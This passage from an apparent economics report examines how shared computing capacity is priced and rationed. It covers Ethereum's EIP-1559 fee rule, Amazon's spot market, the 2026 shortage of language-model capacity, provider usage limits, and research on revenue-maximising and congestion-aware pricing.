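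If two agents swap both preferences and places, total loads stay the same, so an operator can't detect the change from totals alone. An operator that can follow individual accounts can look for one that moves from B to A when A has become slower and more expensive and B has not. One such move may be a mistake by an agent that chooses with some randomness. If an account keeps making these moves, its agent's objective has changed or the agent is responding to something other than delay and price.

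## Pricing shared computation in practice

Several large systems already divide computing capacity among customers whose aims the operator can't see. Ethereum raises a public price when demand is high. Amazon used to auction its spare servers and now posts a price for them. Companies that sell language models mostly charge fixed prices and limit how much each customer can use.

| System | What the operator sees | What it charges | How often the price changes | Who keeps the money |
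|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's base fee | Computation used in the last block | One price per unit of computation | Every block, about 13 seconds in 2021 | Nobody |
| Amazon's spot market until 2017 | Customers' bids and its own spare servers | One price per type of server and location | Whenever Amazon chose | Amazon |
| Amazon's spot market since 2017 | Spare servers and longer-term demand | One price per type of server and location | Gradually | Amazon |
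| Language-model subscriptions | Each account's use | A flat fee, with limits on use | Seldom | The provider |
| Language models billed by use | Each account's use | A fixed price per token | Seldom | The provider |

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Its users pay to add transactions to the record, which grows one block at a time. The network measures the computation in a transaction in units called gas. Sending money takes 21,000 units, and running a program can take far more. Until August 2021, users bid for space in a block and paid what they bid, so they had to guess what others would offer. A reform called EIP-1559 then introduced a base fee, a price per unit of gas that users must pay for every transaction in a block.

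Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, give the rule for changing the fee $b$ after a block that used $G$ units of gas:

$$b \leftarrow b\left(1+\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{G-G^*}{G^*}\right).$$

The target $G^*$ was 15 million units, and a block could hold up to 30 million. If the fee is 40 Gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and a block uses 24 million units, the block is 60% above target. The fee rises by an eighth of that, or 7.5%, to 43 Gwei. The fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. A run of full blocks would double the fee in about 80 seconds.

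This is a version of the capacity rule described earlier, except that the fee changes by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The fee keeps load near a target the designers chose, and doesn't measure the harm one more transaction does. The network destroys the base fee, so nobody profits directly by keeping it high. In 2021, miners assembled the blocks and kept only a small tip.

A user states the most it will pay in total and the most it will tip. With a limit of 60 Gwei and a maximum tip of 2, it pays 47 when the base fee is 45. When the base fee is 59, it pays 60, including a tip of 1. If the base fee is above 60, it waits. Stating its true limit is usually the user's best strategy, because a high limit no longer means a high payment.

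Liu and colleagues compared the two weeks before the reform with two weeks in the second half of August. They used four computers in North America and Europe to monitor waiting transactions, and allowed for changes in the price of ether and the time of day. Waiting times fell significantly, even for users who kept bidding in the old way, while fees stayed about the same. Prices within a block also varied less as more users adopted the new bids. In a typical block those users paid 45 Gwei, compared with 54 for users who kept the old format, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

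The base fee may not be the only reason waits got shorter. The reform also doubled the maximum size of a block, so the network could absorb a burst of demand and make up for it later with smaller blocks. An operator of model servers could copy this only by leaving about half its capacity idle on average, which is expensive when GPUs are scarce.

### Too slow and too fast at once

*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) finds that the adjustment rate of one eighth is sometimes too fast and sometimes too slow. It was too slow on 14 August 2021, when a sale of digital collectibles raised the average bid from about 41 Gwei to 1,360 within two blocks. At 12.5% a block, the base fee would need 30 full blocks, or six and a half minutes, to rise that much. Until it does, the users who offer the highest tips get their transactions included, much as they did in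 the old auction. One miner earned 45.6 ether for a block during this burst, compared with about 2 for a block just before it.

When demand was steady, the same rate was too fast. Over the next 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 Gwei, but blocks swung between empty and full. To see why, suppose that before each block, users arrive with transactions totaling 30 million units, and their maximum fees are spread evenly between 29 and 31 Gwei. A fee of 30 would fill exactly half of every block. But if the fee starts at 29.5 and unsuccessful users give up, the fee never settles at 30.

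| Block | Base fee (Gwei) | Gas used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 30 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 27.6 | 30 |
| 6 | 31.0 | 0 |

Near the target, each change multiplies the fee's deviation by $1-E/8$, where $E$ is the percentage of load that leaves when the fee rises by 1%. The fee settles if $E$ is below 16. Here the users are so alike that $E$ is 30, so the fee does not settle. In the two-endpoint example, with a limit of 50 on A and a toll of 5 cents, $E$ is 1, so the same rule would close only an eighth of the gap with each change. Copies of one model that place similar values on similar jobs would be more like the users in the table than those in the two-endpoint example.

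*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) predicted before the reform that the fee would settle under some conditions and become chaotic under others, depending on the adjustment rate. But Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues prove in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022) that the average block size stays close to the target even when the fee never settles. Reijsbergen and colleagues measured an average of 52.3% of the maximum, slightly above the target of 50%. The excess arises partly because a 12.5% rise followed by a 12.5% fall leaves the fee 1.6% lower, so full blocks have to be slightly more common than empty ones to keep it level.

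As in the earlier examples of oscillation, the average is misleading, because nearly a quarter of the blocks were more than 95% full. Reijsbergen and colleagues propose varying the adjustment rate. If the last eight blocks were on average less than a quarter full or more than three-quarters full, the rate rises by 0.025. Otherwise it falls by 5% of its value. In simulations based on the first weeks of data, this reduced the share of nearly full blocks from 23% to 5%, while halving the fixed rate reduced it only to 19%. The simulated users didn't try to manipulate the fee, and Reijsbergen and colleagues leave open how strategic users or miners would respond. For instance, a group of miners that controlled most of the network could produce empty blocks until the base fee was close to zero, and then collect the users' bids as tips.

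Many of Ethereum's users are automated trading programs, which makes it one of the few large tests of congestion pricing on software that acts for itself. The theory fits these traders only in part, because their gains depend on the order of transactions as well as on the load. A trader that spots a price difference between two exchanges, for example, needs to act before its rivals. The base fee doesn't cover transaction order, so traders pay miners separately for it, and these payments became a much larger share of miners' revenue after the reform. An operator whose agents race one another for the same ticket or bargain would face the same problem.

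### Amazon's spot market

Amazon began selling its spare servers by auction in December 2009. A customer stated the most it would pay per hour, and Amazon announced a "spot" price for each type of server in each location. Customers who had bid at least the spot price got servers, and all paid that price. If the price later rose above a customer's bid, Amazon took the server back. Customers could see only the price, not one another's bids or how many servers were free.

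Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues examined Amazon's published price histories in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* and concluded that Amazon usually didn't set the price where demand met its spare capacity, which would have been close to the market-clearing tolls described earlier. Most of the time, the prices looked as if Amazon had drawn them at random from a narrow range, using a hidden minimum price that kept changing. Customers who studied the history to learn about demand would mostly have been studying this minimum. The researchers inferred the minimum from prices alone, since Amazon didn't publish its method.

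A hidden minimum price isn't necessarily bad for customers, since the servers may cost more to run than the bids would cover. But when the price moves at random, an agent can't use it to judge how much its job would delay or displace others, and customers can't tell how much capacity is unused.

Amazon dropped bidding in late 2017. Prices now follow longer-term supply and demand, and customers pay the current price, though they can still set a maximum. Amazon said it made the change for simplicity, so that customers would no longer have to analyse price histories and devise a bidding strategy.

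A price that changes slowly can't match demand to capacity every hour, so Amazon also interrupts jobs with two minutes' notice when it needs the servers. Under the auction, a customer nine hours into a ten-hour calculation could bid high to reduce the risk of losing its server. Now the price is steadier, but customers can't protect their jobs by bidding more, because Amazon decides which ones to stop.

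### The shortage of 2026

Language-model providers faced a similar choice when agents increased demand faster than providers could add capacity. OpenAI's service for developers processed 6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, weekly use rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*.

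In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At these rates, if capacity initially matched demand and prices didn't change, demand would be 1.7 times capacity six months later. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the providers knows how large the models behind current demand are. In November, its *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

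Long requests made the shortage worse. Epoch AI calculated that the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's leading generation at the time, could produce 20 billion tokens of output a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in some agents' work, they could produce only 500 million. A long request therefore takes 40 times as much capacity as a short one but contains only about 14 times as many tokens, so charging the same price for every token would undercharge for long requests.

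The strain made the service less reliable. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Claude service for developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. That amounts to nearly 23 hours of interruption, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability customers expect from established cloud services. The software company Retool moved its agent tool to an OpenAI model because of the outages, although its founder preferred Anthropic's. Anthropic was in effect rationing capacity through delays and failures, which gave the customers who cared most about reliability the strongest reason to leave.

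Providers couldn't quickly add servers either. *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the companies SemiAnalysis asked for 64 GPUs of an older type had sold out, and that customers had already reserved all new capacity due before August or September. Building too much was also a risk. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was better to lose customers in the short term than to go bankrupt by overestimating demand.

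### Prices that move and prices that don't

GPU rental prices rose in response to the shortage. The hourly rent for a Blackwell chip went from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months to April, according to an index that Hindustan Times cites. By October, rents for the older H200 chip had risen 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the rise at 143% from the same data, but Asianet Newsable describes that figure as the gap between current rents and those expected for an ageing chip.

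Rents also moved in both directions. In the last week of November, the implied price of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the newer B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX reportedly cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 while it looked for a tenant to replace Anthropic on 50,000 other chips (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

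The price at any moment is harder to determine. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). S&P Global Energy has since begun publishing daily prices for four Nvidia models, with separate figures for ordinary rentals and those the owner can interrupt.

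Customers who bought tokens or subscriptions mostly saw new limits instead of hourly prices. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists several changes from the spring of 2026.

| Provider | Change | What an agent's owner could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter session limits, and temporarily double usage at off-peak hours | Move work to quieter hours |
| GitHub Copilot | New caps on heavy use | Wait, or switch to another model |
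| Windsurf | Daily and weekly quotas instead of credits | Pay for more at standard token prices |
| OpenAI Codex, for companies | Charges per token instead of per message | Shorten the work |

Anthropic's peak hours ran from 5 a.m. to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. An allowance that goes twice as far outside those hours works like a price that is twice as high during them, but only for owners who would otherwise reach the limit. The price is zero for everyone else, so they have no reason to move a peak-hour job that could run at midnight.

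When every message costs the same, whether it leads to a one-line reply or an hour of work, agents' owners have no reason to keep their jobs small. A fixed price per token corrects this by making owners pay more for larger jobs, but they still pay nothing extra for running those jobs at the busiest time.

### Why providers ration

Competition is one reason providers use limits instead of higher prices. Hindustan Times notes that price increases have been among the few ways to deal with such shortages, but could be dangerous for companies competing for users. A customer may wait an hour after reaching a limit, but may compare providers after seeing a higher price. Subscriptions also leave little room for pricing individual jobs, since an owner who has paid for the month pays nothing extra for the next job until reaching a limit.

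Limits also make the load more predictable. In the two-endpoint example, a toll of 5 cents keeps 50 agents on A. If every agent's private value for A then rises by 2 cents, 70 agents use A at the same toll. A cap of 50 holds however much the agents value A. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when an authority doesn't know how people will respond, it should prefer a limit to a price if the damage from getting the quantity wrong rises steeply. This is true of servers close to capacity, where a few extra jobs can cause long delays or an outage.

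The drawback of a limit on each account is that it can turn away jobs the server has room for. Suppose a server has room for 100 jobs and two owners may each run 50. If one owner has 80 jobs and the other has 30, the server runs 50 for the first and 30 for the second, so it turns 30 jobs away while 20 places are empty. The provider can promise more places than it has and hope that customers don't all use them at once. But agents that work around the clock are more likely than people to use their full allowance, so this is riskier than it used to be.

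Providers do offer some choices between lower prices and faster service. OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a batch service in 2024 that halved the price of jobs that could wait up to 24 hours. An owner chooses it if the delay costs them less than half the normal price, so the provider separates urgent jobs from patient ones without asking owners for their delay weights. In 2025, OpenAI added a priority service, which charges more for speed. Like frozen tolls, these discounts and surcharges stay the same whether the servers are busy or idle.

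Prices can also vary with the time of day. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek cut its prices by 50% to 75% for eight hours a day, when demand was low, and ended the discount that September. The schedule was still fixed in advance. An agent can read a changing price more easily than a person can, so the usual objection that customers dislike complicated prices may weaken as agents make more of the purchases. The agents' owners would still want a limit on the bill.

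### Charges and limits for tools

The tools that agents call mostly use quotas as well. GitHub's API has long allowed each registered user 5,000 requests an hour, and anonymous users 60. It also limits each user to 900 points a minute. A typical request to read data uses one point, and a request to change data uses five. These point values work like prices for different kinds of load, but they stay the same when the servers are quiet, and an owner can't buy another's unused points.

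A refusal usually includes a time to wait before retrying. If a server refuses many agents in the same second and gives them all the same waiting time, they will all return at once and overload it again, like the agents that jumped between two endpoints. Adding a random delay to each agent's wait spreads them out, and the operator can do this without knowing their objectives.

Some tools charge for each use. Anthropic's web search cost 10 dollars per thousand searches when it launched in 2025. That July, the network company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets website owners require AI crawlers to pay before receiving a page. Each owner sets one price per request. Such a fee discourages waste, but it can be far from the marginal-cost toll, since an extra request barely slows other visitors at a quiet hour but delays them a great deal during an overload. Owners may also want payment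 for their content, which is unrelated to congestion.

### Operators that want revenue

So far, the operator's goal has been to minimize social cost. A company that sells computing wants revenue instead, and whether that changes the prices it sets depends on how similar its customers are.

Suppose a company owns endpoint A in the two-endpoint example, and B is free. If the agents have no private values, a toll of $\tau$ cents leaves $100-10\tau$ of them on A. Revenue is highest at 5 cents, which is also the efficient toll. The agents on A always end up as well off as those on B, so the company collects the full value of the time they save and earns most when that saving is largest. Frank Knight's private road owner charged the efficient price for the same reason. The agents gain nothing, since each still bears a total cost of 10 cents.

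If the agents again have private values for A from 0.1 to 10 cents, the load on A is about $100-5\tau$. Revenue is highest at a toll of 10 cents, with 50 agents on A, while the efficient toll is 6.7 cents, with 67 agents. Agents that strongly prefer A will pay more than the cost of the delay they cause, so the company earns more by charging them a higher toll, even though fewer agents use A. Social cost is 373 cents at the company's toll and 330 at the efficient one.

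A company that sells fast and slow tiers may also gain from keeping the slow tier slow. The French engineer Jules Dupuit observed in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third, rather than to save the cost of a roof. A customer can't easily tell whether a cheap model service is slow because the servers are full or because the provider wants to sell the faster one.

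Competition limits these markups, but it doesn't always reduce congestion. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, simulated sellers that share one congested resource, like brokers reselling capacity on the same servers. In every round, each seller chose a price between 0.05 and 0.95, and customers went to the cheapest. The sellers didn't know how demand depended on price and learned through a form of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network.

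Two sellers with no memory of earlier prices settled at 0.15, the higher of the two prices at which neither would gain by changing its own. Sellers that remembered more rounds sometimes kept prices higher, though well below what they would have charged as a cartel. Two sellers that remembered two rounds and stopped experimenting sooner both charged around 0.35. Three sellers usually ended at 0.05, the lowest price available, although Zai and Berry mention that three can also reach higher prices if they stop experimenting early. These results come from a few simulated markets in which the sellers made no agreements.

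Zai and Berry compare these prices with competitive and collusive ones, not with the efficient toll. To see the difference, suppose each customer's congestion cost equals $X$, the total service the sellers provide. In their model, the last customer values the service at $1-X$, so at price $p$ the market settles where $1-X=p+X$.

| Price | Service sold | Sellers' total revenue | Customers' gain after price and congestion | Total gain |
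|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.154 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.167 |
| 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.124 | 0.038 | 0.162 |

The efficient price here is one third, almost exactly the price that looks like collusion. Three competing sellers charge far too little to control congestion, because a seller that raises its price loses all its customers while its rivals get most of the benefit of reduced congestion. But customers do best at the lowest price, even after accounting for congestion, unless they get some of the revenue back. A regulator who broke up the collusion would therefore help customers but overcrowd the servers. A separate toll on use of the shared resource, with the revenue returned to customers, could limit congestion without the harm that collusion does to customers.

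Model providers usually have their own servers, so a provider that attracts too many customers slows down its own service. Guo, Bai and Jin (2026), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, study how one such provider should set its price when a routing service such as OpenRouter lets customers divide their work among rivals. The provider moves first, and the customers respond. Customer $i$ sends $f_{ij}$ tokens to provider $j$ so as to minimise

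$$\sum_j f_{ij}\,\bigl(w_p\,p_j + w_q\,Q_j + w_d\,d_{ij} - b_j\bigr).$$

Here $p_j$ is the price, $d_{ij}$ is the delay before the answer starts, and $b_j$ is how much customers value the provider's model. Congestion $Q_j$ is the provider's total load divided by its capacity, and the weights $w$ measure how much customers care about each factor. This is close to the cost function used throughout this report. Guo and colleagues prove that for any set of prices the customers have exactly one equilibrium.

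The provider can't see the weights or the values $b_j$, so the method estimates them from traffic by finding the ones whose predicted equilibrium best matches what customers did. Guo and colleagues collected three months of OpenRouter data on 20 popular models and 20 apps, and treated each app as one customer. In a test on coding apps, the fitted model explained about 90% of the variation in traffic. Leaving out congestion or the perceived values made the fit worse.

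The provider then searches for its most profitable price. To save time, the method keeps the most important rivals and merges the rest into one. In four test markets of four to 13 models, it took one to five seconds to find prices that yielded 95% to 98.5% of the highest possible profit. These profits are calculated from the fitted model, not from actual sales, and the rivals' prices stay fixed while the provider chooses its own. Guo and colleagues leave competition among several such providers to future work, so their results don't show whether prices would settle or rise if every provider used the method.

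The same fit could help an operator who wanted low social cost, because it estimates the average weight that customers give to delay. It would be less useful for learning what any one agent wants, because the values $b_j$ are the same for every customer. An app that needs one particular model for legal work and an app that could use any model therefore appear to have the same preferences. Guo and colleagues also had to estimate the providers' capacities from traffic and advertised speeds. A provider could measure its own capacity directly, but not its rivals'.
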